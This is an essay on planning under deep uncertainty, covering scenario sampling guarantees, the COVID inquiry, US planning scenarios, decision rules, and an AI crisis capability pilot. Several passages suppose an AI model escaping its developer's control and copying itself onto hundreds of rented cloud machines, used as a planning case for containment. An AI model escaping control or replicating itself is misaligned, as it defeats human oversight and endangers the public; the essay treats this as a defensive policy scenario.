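Engineers who design for uncertain conditions can sometimes get stronger guarantees. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi set out the scenario approach in *Uncertain convex programs* (2005), and Campi and Simone Garatti found the sharpest form of its main result in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008). In this work, a "scenario" is one random sample of the uncertain conditions, such as the wind load on a bridge on a particular day, rather than a story.

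The engineer wants the cheapest design *x* that meets a requirement, written f(x, δ) ≤ 0, for nearly all values of the uncertain condition δ. She draws *N* samples and finds the cheapest design that meets the requirement in all of them:

minimise cᵀx subject to f(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

Call the solution x\*. It works for every sample by construction, so the open question is how often it will fail on a new one. That is its violation probability, V(x\*), which *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) describes as the probability of violating an unseen constraint sampled from the same space. If the design has *d* adjustable quantities, then for any failure rate ε:

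P(V(x\*) > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *N*. The failure rate ε is a limit on the probability that the design fails in the next case it meets. The sum on the right limits the probability that the samples were unluckily mild and led the engineer to a design that fails more often than ε. If the sum is 1 per cent, she can be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most ε.

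*Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) lists the standard conditions. The samples must be independent and come from the same distribution. The problem must be convex, which roughly means that if two designs meet the requirement in a given scenario, any blend of them does too. The sampled problem must always have exactly one best solution.

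The guarantee is easy to calculate when only one quantity is adjustable. Suppose a water company must decide how many days' supply to keep in reserve. It draws 90 outages at random from all those it might face and sets the reserve to match the longest. Let *t* be the length that exactly 5 per cent of outages exceed. The reserve can fall short in more than 5 per cent of outages only if all 90 sampled outages were shorter than *t*. Each had a 95 per cent chance of being shorter, so the chance that all 90 were is 0.95⁹⁰, or just under 1 per cent. The company can therefore be 99 per cent confident that its reserve will fall short in at most 5 per cent of outages.

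With five outages instead of 90, the equation becomes (1 − ε)⁵ = 0.01, which gives an ε of about 0.60. At the same confidence, the company could claim only that the reserve will fall short in at most 60 per cent of outages.

A design with more adjustable quantities requires more samples, because it can be fitted more closely to the cases the engineer has already seen. With ten quantities, the company would need about 370 samples for the assurance that 90 gave it with one. With only five samples, going from one quantity to two raises the bound from 60 to about 78 per cent. For the water reserve, Calafiore and Campi's first bound would have required 1,999 samples, compared with 90 under the 2008 result.

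The engineer does not need to know the probability distribution or even the range of possible values, as *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) points out. She can also discard some extreme samples to get a cheaper design, as long as she draws more samples to compensate. Convexity is not always essential either. According to *Probabilistic feasibility guarantees for solution sets to uncertain variational inequalities* (2020), researchers have extended the approach to much more general decisions by assessing the risk of failure after finding the solution.

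### Why the theorem doesn't cover policy scenarios

A government whose plan has passed five scenarios can't claim even a bound of 60 per cent, because the theorem depends on how the samples were drawn.

Policy teams choose their scenarios rather than drawing them at random. GO-Science's experts voted for a set they found diverse and interesting, and Mengesha and colleagues preferred severe cases. Both are sensible ways to choose scenarios that provoke thought.

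The scenarios are also few, and they aren't independent, because the same people usually write them in the same months from the same evidence about AI trends. If five scenarios were minor variations on two independent draws, the bound would be 90 per cent instead of 60.

The most serious problem is that no known distribution produces both the scenarios and the future. The engineer doesn't need to know the distribution to use the theorem, but her samples must come from it. The water company could meet this condition by sampling outages from a long record, provided that future outages resemble past ones. A team writing AI scenarios has no comparable source to sample from.

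A team could recover part of the guarantee by sampling combinations at random. The six five-point axes in GO-Science's 2026 set allow 15,625 combinations. Suppose a department settles on a plan, then draws 90 combinations at random and judges that the plan works in every one. It can then be 99 per cent confident that it would judge the plan a failure in no more than about 780 of the 15,625, or 5 per cent. This figure is a share of the declared combinations, not the probability that the plan will fail in 2030, because there is no reason to assume the combinations are equally likely to happen.

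Deliberately chosen scenarios are often better than random ones for refuting a claim. If a plan fails in 1 per cent of cases, 90 random draws have about a 40 per cent chance of missing the flaw, while a security engineer who knows where such plans usually break may find it at the first attempt. However, chosen scenarios can't be used to estimate how often the plan fails.

### The missing pandemic

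The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024) lists reliance on a single influenza scenario as one of five major flaws in how Britain assessed risks before COVID-19.

Officials did have another scenario for human infectious disease, based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. But the two differed in both the type of disease and its scale, as the 2019 figures show:

| | Pandemic | Limited outbreak |
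|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 820,000 deaths | No scenario |
| Another emerging disease | No scenario | 200 deaths |

COVID-19 belongs in the lower left cell. If officials had listed all four combinations, they would have seen the gap and had to give a reason for leaving it. It is easy to pick the right axes in hindsight, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that another coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses. It rejected the suggestion by several witnesses and departments that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event that could not reasonably have been anticipated.

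The Inquiry found that the assessments also did not always state or explain their assumptions. The influenza scenario left out the effect of any countermeasures, while the one for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. The gap between 820,000 deaths and 200 therefore partly reflected different assumptions about the response. The smaller scenario drew on 2013 advice from an expert committee, which had warned that it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond an outbreak of that kind. In the Inquiry's view, the health department made a significant error by still using SARS as the only basis for the scenario.

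Officials assumed that the influenza scenario would represent all pandemics well enough, but a single exception was enough to refute that assumption, and Covid-19 was one. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on a risk-assessment review that the Cabinet Office commissioned in January 2021, recommends challenging the assumption that "planning for higher-level risks will cover lower-level variations". A government that expects an unstoppable disease will prepare to treat the sick and bury the dead, but it may never build the testing and tracing needed to stop a slower-spreading disease, even one that would kill fewer people. The Inquiry found that the government's 2011 influenza plan "was virtually abandoned on its first encounter with the pandemic" (quoted in City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*).

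Listing a scenario did not guarantee that anyone had a plan for it either. Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, it received only two health agencies' interim plans, and it is not satisfied that a UK-wide plan ever existed.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's civil contingencies team from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The aim was to use good risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country needed, then adapt them quickly as events unfolded. Using several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and her team "did not realistically have the capacity". The Royal Academy of Engineering agrees that robust scenarios can take a lot of data and expert time. But most of that effort goes into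 working a scenario out in detail. Noticing that one cell in four was empty would have taken very little effort, and a page or two on a coronavirus pandemic would probably have been enough to raise the question of mass testing.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends on its *About this module* page that governments in the UK move from single worst cases to a wider and more representative range of scenarios. The number of scenarios matters less than how they differ. Ten influenza scenarios with different death tolls would still have left out pandemics caused by other pathogens.

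### Twelve attacks and three natural disasters

In the mid-2000s, the US Department of Homeland Security used 15 National Planning Scenarios to draw up a list of the capabilities that emergency services would need. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Mengesha and colleagues write that this skewed the list towards terrorism at the expense of other threats.

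The best evidence from the time partly contradicts them. In July 2005, GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on how the department had built its list. Officials had identified more than 1,600 tasks, judged about 300 of them critical, and defined 36 capabilities to cover those. GAO found that 30 of the 36 applied to every kind of emergency and the other six were specific to terrorism. According to department officials, about 80 per cent of the necessary tasks would arise whatever the scenario. A set of scenarios made up mostly of attacks therefore need not produce a list of mostly counter-terrorism capabilities, since a building collapse, for example, requires search and rescue whether a bomb or an earthquake caused it.

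GAO's figures describe what was on the list, but a biased set of scenarios does at least as much damage through what it omits. All five of the capabilities for preventing emergencies concerned terrorism. GAO reasonably explains that there is no known way to prevent a hurricane or an earthquake, but people can prevent industrial accidents, which the scenario set excluded. Preventing them may have been another agency's job. GAO did not assess whether the scenarios or capabilities were appropriate, and it reviewed a 2005 draft, while Mengesha and colleagues cite the list published in 2007. The claim of a skew is therefore plausible but not well established.

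The skew would be much larger if officials ranked capabilities by the number of scenarios that call for each one. A capability useful in every attack but no natural disaster would score 12, while one useful in every natural disaster but no attack would score 3. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own method, because if nobody assigns weights to the scenarios, the mix of scenarios acts as the weighting.

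The department told GAO that the scenarios were not predictions and that nobody had meant to rank them by risk. Planners had left out events for which they thought the country already had well-developed and tested capabilities, and events whose demands were a subset of those in a scenario they had included. They left out floods, the most frequent natural disaster in the United States. A single case can refute the claim that an event's demands are a subset of another's. If a flood requires even one critical task that none of the 15 scenarios requires, the claim is false for floods. The argument from existing capabilities is harder to test, because leaving a disaster out of the set also removes a chance to find out whether responders are as ready as planners believe.

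Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast at the end of August 2005, and the failures that followed are sometimes blamed on the government's preoccupation with terrorism. The 15 scenarios included a major hurricane, so an omission there can't explain the failures, but spending may. GAO calculated that almost three-quarters of the department's grant money for emergency services in the 2005 financial year went to three programmes focused on terrorism. Congress had directed most of that spending by law. The scenarios and the budget probably both reflected the priorities that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, so it is hard to say how much effect the scenarios had by themselves.

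### Are conditional guarantees empty?

A critic could reasonably object that these guarantees are worth very little. If the team chooses the axes, a "complete" set could be eight AI scenarios that differ only in the season, the day of the week and the party in power. The team also judges consistency by its own beliefs. The formal method may even do harm, because a minister will find "all 32 combinations" more impressive than "some futures we thought of", although both depend on what the team can imagine.

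Mengesha and colleagues reply that morphological sampling makes bias "declared rather than absent". Another team would draw a different space, but it could see the first team's boundaries and dispute them, which it could not do if the first team had relied on an unstated sense of what matters. State and local officials could count the attacks among the American scenarios, for example, and some told GAO that 12 out of 15 seemed too many.

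A conditional guarantee also rules out overlooking a combination of things the team has already thought of. British officials made this mistake, simple as it sounds. They had thought about pandemics and about new diseases other than influenza, but for years their risk assessment contained no pandemic caused by a new disease other than influenza.

Declaring a bias does little good if nobody acts on the complaints. In October 2013 Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that officials used the national risk assessment inconsistently when deciding how to prevent and mitigate risks. He raised this with Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". The weakness remained in 2019. Outsiders were in a worse position because the full assessment was classified, so they could trace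 only what the government chose to publish.

American critics had somewhat more success. According to Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), the department agreed that year, after complaints from emergency services, to shift its focus from preventing terrorist attacks to preparing for all hazards. The president had ordered an all-hazards approach in 2003. But Mengesha and colleagues say the same 15 scenarios were still shaping the capability list long after the threats had changed.

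The reply therefore works only for teams that publish their assumptions, have critics who know enough to attack them, and are prepared to change the set. For AI, publishing all the assumptions may be unwise if they reveal how to carry out an attack. Mengesha and colleagues think this danger is small for their library, which draws on published sources and describes what governments should be able to do rather than how attackers would act.

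### Beyond the reach of any method

Calculations on the existing axes cannot reveal that an axis is missing. Someone has to think of it or notice it after an incident. The Royal Academy of Engineering warns that readers may take the scenarios they are shown for the only likely ones, and they seem particularly likely to do so when the set is presented as complete.

The methods do not provide likelihoods either. The share of combinations in which a plan fails is not its probability of failure, because that share depends on how finely the team divides its axes. Suppose a team has three axes with two values each, and its plan fails whenever access to powerful models is open and the authorities notice an incident late. The plan then fails in two of the eight combinations, or 25 per cent. If the team splits open access into models that developers released and models that thieves leaked, the plan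 fails in four of 12 combinations, or 33 per cent, although the plan is no worse and the world is no more dangerous.

Scenarios can't prove that an AI system is safe, because safety is a claim about every case that could arise, including cases outside the scenario axes and cases within each combination that no scenario describes. Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards held in all twelve of its loss-of-control scenarios. If engineers ran each scenario as a realistic test, the result is useful evidence about those twelve situations. If a panel talked the scenarios through, the result is evidence that the panel could not see how the safeguards would fail. Even if the twelve were independent random draws from everything the system will ever encounter, they would support only the claim, at 99 per cent confidence, that the safeguards fail in no more than about 32 per cent of cases.

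## Comparing policies without agreed probabilities

If everyone agreed on the scenarios' probabilities, a government could calculate each policy's expected loss by multiplying its loss in each scenario by that scenario's probability and adding the results. It would then choose the policy with the lowest expected loss. Without agreed probabilities, it needs another rule, and sensible rules can recommend different policies.

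### Three decision rules

Suppose a government can afford one of three AI policies. It can impose release rules, which require developers to pass safety checks before releasing a model. It can build response capacity, meaning the staff, legal powers and contacts needed to deal with a crisis. Or it can wait for better evidence. Its advisers estimate the loss from each policy in four scenarios, counting both the harm and the cost of the policy. The figures are invented.

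| Loss | Misused release | Escaped model | Mild | Foreign model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release rules | 10 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Response capacity | 45 | 55 | 25 | 55 |
| Waiting | 70 | 80 | 0 | 65 |

In the misused-release scenario, criminals use a newly released model to attack water companies, and safety checks would have prevented most of the harm. The checks do little if a model escapes before its release, or if the criminals use a model from a country that doesn't require them. In the mild scenario, AI progress slows and nothing serious happens, so the government loses only the money it spent.

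Under worst-case choice, a rule from the statistician Abraham Wald, officials choose the policy whose largest loss is smallest. The largest losses are 60 for release rules, 55 for response capacity and 80 for waiting, so officials build response capacity.

Another statistician, L. J. Savage, proposed minimax regret. Regret is the gap, in a given scenario, between a policy's result and that of the best available policy. Writing L(p, s) for the loss from policy *p* in scenario *s*:

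regret(p, s) = L(p, s) − the lowest loss that any available policy has in s

In the misused release scenario, for example, release rules are the best policy, with a loss of 10. Response capacity has a loss of 45, so its regret is 35.

| Regret | Misused release | Escaped model | Mild | Foreign model | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release rules | 0 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Response capacity | 35 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 35 |
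| Waiting | 60 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 60 |

Officials who minimise the largest regret choose release rules. Worst-case choice gives a different result because it compares only the policies' largest losses, 60 and 55. It leaves out the misused-release scenario, in which release rules save 35 points compared with response capacity.

Officials can also set a threshold and choose the policy that meets it in the most scenarios. If they accept a loss of up to 55, response capacity passes in all four scenarios, release rules in two and waiting in one. With a limit of 40, release rules still pass in two, but response capacity passes in only one. Anyone who has seen the table can therefore argue for whichever threshold favours the policy they prefer. Officials can also apply a threshold to regret. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines a robust policy as one with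 small regret across a wide range of futures, judged by several measures of success. If small means 10 or less, release rules pass in three scenarios and the other policies in two each.

A weakness of regret is that it depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose an adviser adds a ban on training advanced models, with a loss of 20 in the escaped-model scenario and 90 in the other three. No one would choose the ban under any of these decision rules. But it reduces the lowest loss in the escaped-model scenario from 55 to 20, so the largest regret for release rules rises to 40, while that for response capacity stays at 35. Minimax regret now favours response capacity, even though neither policy has changed.

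Savage recognised other problems, which Lempert and colleagues summarise. The rule can give too much influence to an unlikely disaster. In a group it can be undemocratic, because a view counts equally whether one person holds it or a hundred. People can also manipulate the result by misreporting their views.

### How likely the mild scenario has to be

Now suppose the mild scenario has probability *m* and the other three share the rest equally. The expected losses are:

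- release rules: 30m + 43.3(1 − m)
- response capacity: 25m + 51.7(1 − m)
- waiting: 71.7(1 − m)

Waiting has the lowest expected loss only if *m* is above about 49 per cent. Below that, release rules do best. Response capacity, the worst-case choice, is never best when the other three scenarios are equally likely, as assumed here. It can be best otherwise, because it has a lower expected loss than release rules whenever the probability of the misused release is below one in eight.

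Officials who want to avoid probabilities may average the losses across scenarios. Release rules then have the lowest average loss at 40, followed by response capacity at 45 and waiting at about 54. If a consultant adds two more versions of the mild scenario, set in different years but with the same losses, the averages become 36.7 for release rules, 38.3 for response capacity and 35.8 for waiting. Waiting now has the lowest average because the mild scenario makes up half of the set instead of a quarter, even though a mild future is no more likely than before.

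The extra copies don't change the results of worst-case choice or minimax regret, because a repeated scenario can't produce a new largest loss or regret. They can change the result of a threshold rule. With a threshold of 20, release rules and waiting each pass in one scenario originally, but waiting passes in three after the copies are added.

### Robust decision making

In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues to predict the coming war with their computer simulations of combat. The modellers declined, saying their simulations provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

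Robust decision making, which grew out of that debate, uses such models to find out when a plan would fail. In outline, the method of Lempert and colleagues works as follows:

1. The people involved list the available policies, the uncertainties they can't control, the measures of success and the ways these might affect one another.
2. Analysts build a simulation and run each policy through a large, varied set of futures, from hundreds to millions.
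3. They calculate regret and look for a policy that keeps it small in most futures.
4. A computer searches for futures in which that policy fails.
5. The participants revise the policy, often so that it responds to new information, and test it again.
6. For the failures they can't remove, they ask how likely those futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

Later versions add "scenario discovery", in which an algorithm looks for conditions that the failures share. It might find that response capacity fails mostly when cloud companies take more than three days to notice an escaped model and the model can run on cheap machines. That combination then becomes a scenario for officials to discuss. Planners usually write scenarios before they know which ones matter to the plan, but here they draw the scenarios from the plan's failures.

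Lempert and colleagues tried the method on a century of economic growth and pollution, using a simple simulation of a rich North and a poor South. One policy, No Increase, set each region a firm near-term target for pollution. It did well in many futures, so they had the computer search for the future in which it did worst. In that future, cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and holding to the target wrecked the South's economy. No Increase scored −7 per cent on a measure combining human welfare and the environment, while the best alternative scored 6 per cent.

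The team then designed Safety Valve, which relaxed the target if costs went above 1 per cent of a region's output. This avoided many of the earlier failures, but the team searched again and found a future in which relaxing the target was a mistake, because pollution in the South grew until waves of epidemics devastated the population. Safety Valve scored −10 per cent in that future, compared with −2 per cent for a policy of looser targets that nobody could relax.

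This last future was odd because the simulated leaders of the South cared nothing about human health. The team suggests that participants might reject such a future or correct the simulation, but warns that perverse scenarios sometimes happen. If analysts delete every strange failure, their policy will look robust only because they haven't tested it properly.

Safety Valve had high regret in 51 of 2,278 sampled futures. That is about 2 per cent of the sample, not the probability of those futures. The last step is to find the policy that does best in those 51 futures and work out how likely they would have to be to justify switching to it. The 49 per cent in the invented table is the same kind of threshold. Release rules have their largest regret in the mild scenario, and waiting is better only if that scenario is more than 49 per cent likely. Officials only have to agree on whether the probability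 is above or below 49 per cent, not on its exact value.

The main obstacle to using the method for AI is building the simulation. Water managers can calculate how a new reservoir would perform in a dry decade. To simulate the escaped model, a programmer would have to specify how fast it copies itself, how soon cloud companies notice and how governments respond, with little evidence for any of these. Running the program a million times would explore many combinations of those assumptions, but none of the mechanisms the programmer left out. Lempert and colleagues say their approach is most vulnerable when the futures aren't diverse enough, and advise analysts to include doubtful ones at first.

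Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. It is therefore fair to judge the method by the decisions it leads to, but there is little evidence on those yet. Robustness also suits some people more than others. Lempert and colleagues point out that an entrepreneur willing to risk a great deal for a fortune may care most about the few futures with huge gains. People who expect AI to cure major diseases could object to the invented table on similar grounds, unless its losses include the benefits that release rules would delay.

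### Adaptive pathways and signposts

Safety Valve changed course when costs rose. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to plan such changes in advance. Planners identify a tipping point for each possible action, the condition under which it no longer meets its objective. For example, a dyke might be high enough until the sea rises by half a metre. The date when that happens may vary by decades between scenarios, but planners can still agree on the sea level at which the dyke is no longer high enough.

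Planners next work out which actions could take over at each tipping point, and map the possible sequences. Early actions differ in how many later routes they leave open. Planners then choose what to do now, prepare for some later steps and agree on signposts to monitor. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* illustrates this with a water management plan for the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands, and concludes that the approach is worth further testing and use.

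In the escaped-model case, a lead agency with night-time contacts at the cloud companies would no longer be enough once thousands of small firms owned machines that could run an advanced model. At that tipping point, the agency might turn to a remote shut-off built into the chips. But this would work only on chips sold after manufacturers added the feature, so a government that waited for the tipping point would be unable to shut off most of the machines. A suitable signpost would be the share of capable machines outside the largest companies, and officials would agree in advance on the value at which they would review the plan.

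That value has to allow time to act. Suppose a new law takes 18 months to pass, and the length of task that AI can complete unaided doubles every six months (both figures are invented). If ministers want the law in force by the time AI can complete 40-hour tasks, they must start when it can complete five-hour ones, because 18 months allows three doublings. If progress speeds up to a doubling every three months, they will have only nine months and the law will come too late. Policymakers who use signposts therefore still need to forecast how quickly conditions will change, even though they do not have to agree on the probability of a disaster.

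Choosing signposts that give timely and reliable signals is a research problem in itself, and *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* addresses it for climate adaptation. Mengesha (2026) discusses the same difficulty for AI in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, noting that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. Monitoring also needs funding every year, and without that funding it tends to become occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

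Signposts are also of limited use if nobody knows how others will respond to them. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies state what they would do in specified scenarios and what would trigger those actions. Companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha argues that organisations can tell each other their plans even if they disagree about the probability of a disaster.

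Mengesha supports this with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players had to jointly contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, partly because each player expected too little from the others. A registry could correct those expectations, but companies still wouldn't know where the danger begins, so they might file plans with triggers set too high to be useful.

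### The capability-planning pilot

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot that applies these ideas to AI crises without a simulation. Instead, researchers judge how useful each government capability would be in each scenario. The scenarios cover four classes of threat, each with its own three two-way axes:

| Threat class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Access to the AI is concentrated or diffuse; harm is tangible or intangible; AI has or has not begun to improve itself recursively |
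| Concentration of power | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does; the actor is authorised or not; AI acts alone or a human approves the action |
| AI and biology | Intended or not; authorised or not; access concentrated or diffuse |
| AI and cyberattack | Intended or not; access concentrated or diffuse; AI acts alone or a human approves the action |

The paper doesn't explain why its matrix has 28 scenarios instead of the 32 that these axes allow, or why a chart in its appendix uses 29.

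A capability in the pilot is a function applied to a target, such as containing a model's deployment. There are 65 of them. For each capability and scenario, the raters answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Is the capability applicable, meaning that the scenario creates a need for it?
- Is it deployable, meaning that a competent government could put it to use in time without specific preparation?
- Is it necessary, meaning that the response would fail without it and there is no realistic substitute?

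The raters also rate each capability's effectiveness as negligible, partial or major, and its side effects on a three-point scale. The lowest side-effect rating means that using the capability has no downside beyond the money and effort it takes. The highest means severe harm, such as damage that lasts for years after the government stops using it. If a capability isn't applicable, the raters leave the other questions blank.

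Ratings can depend on when a government acts. Cutting off an escaped model's servers might work well on the first day but be useless after the model has spread. Raters therefore go through each scenario in stages. They judge effectiveness, necessity and side effects at the earliest stage when the action is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. They judge deployability at the last stage before delay makes the results worse, because that gives an unprepared government its best chance of carrying out the action.

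Mengesha and colleagues then rank the capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each one passes a rule:

| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | is applicable and at least partly effective, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | has a major effect, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
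| Load-bearing | is necessary and at least partly effective |
| Worst-case | is necessary and at least partly effective, and the scenario threatens human existence |

All five are threshold rules, despite some of their names. The "no-regret" rule doesn't measure regret as Savage defined it, because it doesn't compare a capability with the best alternative. The "worst-case" rule doesn't minimize the worst loss either.

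Mobilising institutions and taking joint international action ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest that a government could start on coordination before it settles how much risk to accept. However, coordination seldom decides the outcome, even though it helps in most crises. Under the decisive-only rule, institutional mobilisation passed in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment ranked first with 32 per cent.

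The agreement between the other four rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use the same effectiveness threshold. Capabilities that help a little in many scenarios tend to do well on each of them. The one rule that required a major effect ranked the capabilities differently.

The raters judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities they assessed would generally need preparation. The gap between the capabilities needed in the scenarios and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control, at 62 per cent, followed by concentration of power at 57, biology at 38 and cyberattacks at 36. Existing institutions can apparently handle part of a biological or cyber crisis, but much less of a crisis caused by an escaped model.

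In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were rated necessary. If those ratings are right, a government that builds ten of the 12 may get almost no protection in such a scenario, so working down a ranked list until the money runs out is risky. One scenario about winning a race to AGI had no capability rated necessary. The list may lack something important, or an emergency response may not be able to solve that problem. The number of necessary capabilities varied about as much within a class of scenarios as between classes, so planning a single response to "loss of control" may not be enough.

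According to the pilot, existential scenarios call for four capabilities that global catastrophes don't: containing computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure. Containment is probably useful to governments for more than insurance against the very worst cases. The decisive-only figure of 32 per cent implies that containing deployment passed in about nine of the 28 scenarios, and only seven are existential, so at least two others needed it. These may be cyber scenarios, whose severity the team hadn't rated.

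Mengesha and colleagues also compared their scenarios with GO-Science's five worlds for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two of the worlds, but most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. They reasonably infer that the government can't dismiss these needs as outside its own range of uncertainty. They also call the resulting capabilities "no-regret" across that range, which is a stronger claim. In a slow world most of these crises wouldn't happen, and the government would have paid for capabilities it didn't use. The rule omits this regret because it covers only scenarios in which a crisis occurs and treats financial cost as acceptable. In the invented table, response capacity has a regret of 25 in the mild scenario entirely because of its cost.

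The researchers stress that the pilot's results are preliminary. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, covering 364 of the 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario. Each was rated at most twice, by the researchers themselves instead of a panel of outside experts. They attribute these limits to a shortage of researchers' time. They also tried using language models as raters, but say such ratings need checking against expert judgement first. The matrix doesn't show which capabilities a particular country already has, how to divide a budget between them or when to invest. Governments need little of this information to follow the pilot's most useful recommendation, which is to decide now which institution will lead in each kind of crisis and check whether its contacts with AI companies and allies work.

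### Does every choice imply a weight?

A Bayesian can object that none of these rules avoids probabilities. Any policy worth choosing has the lowest expected loss under some set of probabilities for the scenarios, because otherwise a random mix of the other policies would do better in every scenario. Officials who choose response capacity over release rules are therefore acting as if the misused release had a probability below one in eight. On this view, they should state that probability so that others can challenge it.

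Savage himself gave the classic argument for this position. He showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if they had probabilities and were maximising expected value. Minimax regret violates those conditions because adding a policy that nobody wants can reverse the order of two others, as the ban example showed.

Climate scientists had a similar argument in 2001, after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions without saying how likely any of them were. Stephen Schneider complained in *Nature* that policymakers needed probabilities to judge the danger, and that if experts didn't supply them, less informed readers would make their own guesses. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences differ from probabilities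 of social futures, because emissions depend on what people choose to do and nobody can observe repeated runs of the twenty-first century. They feared that putting numbers on expert guesses would make them look scientific and hide the uncertainty.

Schneider was right that leaving out probabilities would not stop readers from treating one scenario as the likely one. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised the widespread habit of presenting the highest of a later set of emissions scenarios, which they considered increasingly implausible, as "business as usual".

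Grübler and Nakicenovic have a good point about choices that the reader controls. It makes little sense to tell a minister that there is a 30 per cent chance of her introducing release rules when she is reading the report to decide whether to introduce them. Their point is weaker for choices that other people make. A British minister can't decide whether a foreign developer releases a dangerous model or whether criminals use it, so she has to form some view of how likely each is, even if the evidence is poor.

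A different reply is that choosing a policy implies a range of probabilities, not a precise belief. With the other three scenarios equally likely, release rules have the lowest expected loss if the mild scenario's probability is anywhere from 5 to 45 per cent, so officials can choose them without claiming to know the exact figure. Lempert and colleagues describe their own method as consistent with Bayesian theory but "inverting Bayesian practice", because analysts first look for a good policy and then work out what people would have to believe to reject it. This works well when the range is wide and everyone's beliefs fall inside it. If one minister puts the mild scenario at 30 per cent and another at 60, they will still disagree about whether to wait.

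The range also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose everyone agrees that the mild scenario has a probability of 20 per cent. Release rules are best if the remaining 80 per cent is split equally among the other three scenarios, but response capacity is better if the misused release scenario has a probability of only 5 per cent. The 49 per cent figure alone doesn't show this, so analysts should vary the other weights as well.

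If planners give scenarios no weights, the mix of scenarios acts as the weighting, so the defense some planners offer, that this is neutral, is the weakest reply. The mix can change an average considerably, as it did when the two extra mild scenarios were added, and it can also change the results of rules that count how often a capability passes.

Copying a scenario does not change the result under worst-case choice or minimax regret, but adding a single new one can. Suppose someone adds a scenario in which hackers take over the government's emergency powers and shut down ordinary businesses, with a loss of 70 under response capacity and 60 under the other two policies. Worst-case choice now favours release rules, however unlikely the attack is. A team using this rule no longer has to argue about probabilities, but it will have the same argument about whether the new scenario is plausible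 enough to include.

People who can't agree on a single probability but can agree on limits can compare policies across that range. For example, officials could assume the mild scenario is between 10 and 40 per cent likely, try several ways of dividing the remaining probability among the other scenarios, and check which policy has the lowest expected loss in each case. Lempert and colleagues allow for this kind of analysis, and think probabilities are more useful near the end of a study, when only a few important uncertainties remain. The evidence on forecasting also favours asking experts about a few specific steps rather than whole futures. Their answers may show that one policy is best throughout the range, but if they don't, ministers will have to choose which loss they are more willing to risk.

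## How scenario exercises structure policy deliberation

Comparing policies on paper doesn't help much when officials disagree about whether the danger is real. In a scenario exercise, they set that disagreement aside for a few hours and respond to an event as if it had happened.

### Setting likelihood aside

A scenario exercise lets participants discuss how to respond to an event without first agreeing on how likely it is. Suppose eight British officials meet to discuss the risk of an AI model escaping its developer's control. One puts the chance of an escape in the next year at 20 per cent and another at 1 per cent. In an ordinary meeting, they could spend the whole afternoon on that difference. In an exercise, a facilitator tells them that it is 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a cloud company has found an unfamiliar AI model running on 400 rented machines, and a developer believes the model is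 a copy of its own.

Everyone now has the same facts, so nobody can end the discussion by calling the event unlikely. Playing roles also makes participants turn general opinions into specific decisions. The official playing the home secretary must say whether she will order the company to switch off the machines, and the official playing her lawyer must name the law that allows it. If he can't, the group has found a gap. The company might switch the machines off voluntarily, but someone in government would still need to know whom to call at that hour.

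Scenario exercises are useful under deep uncertainty because they can expose gaps in current legal powers. Lawyers can check whether a power exists without knowing whether the chance of an AI escape is 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

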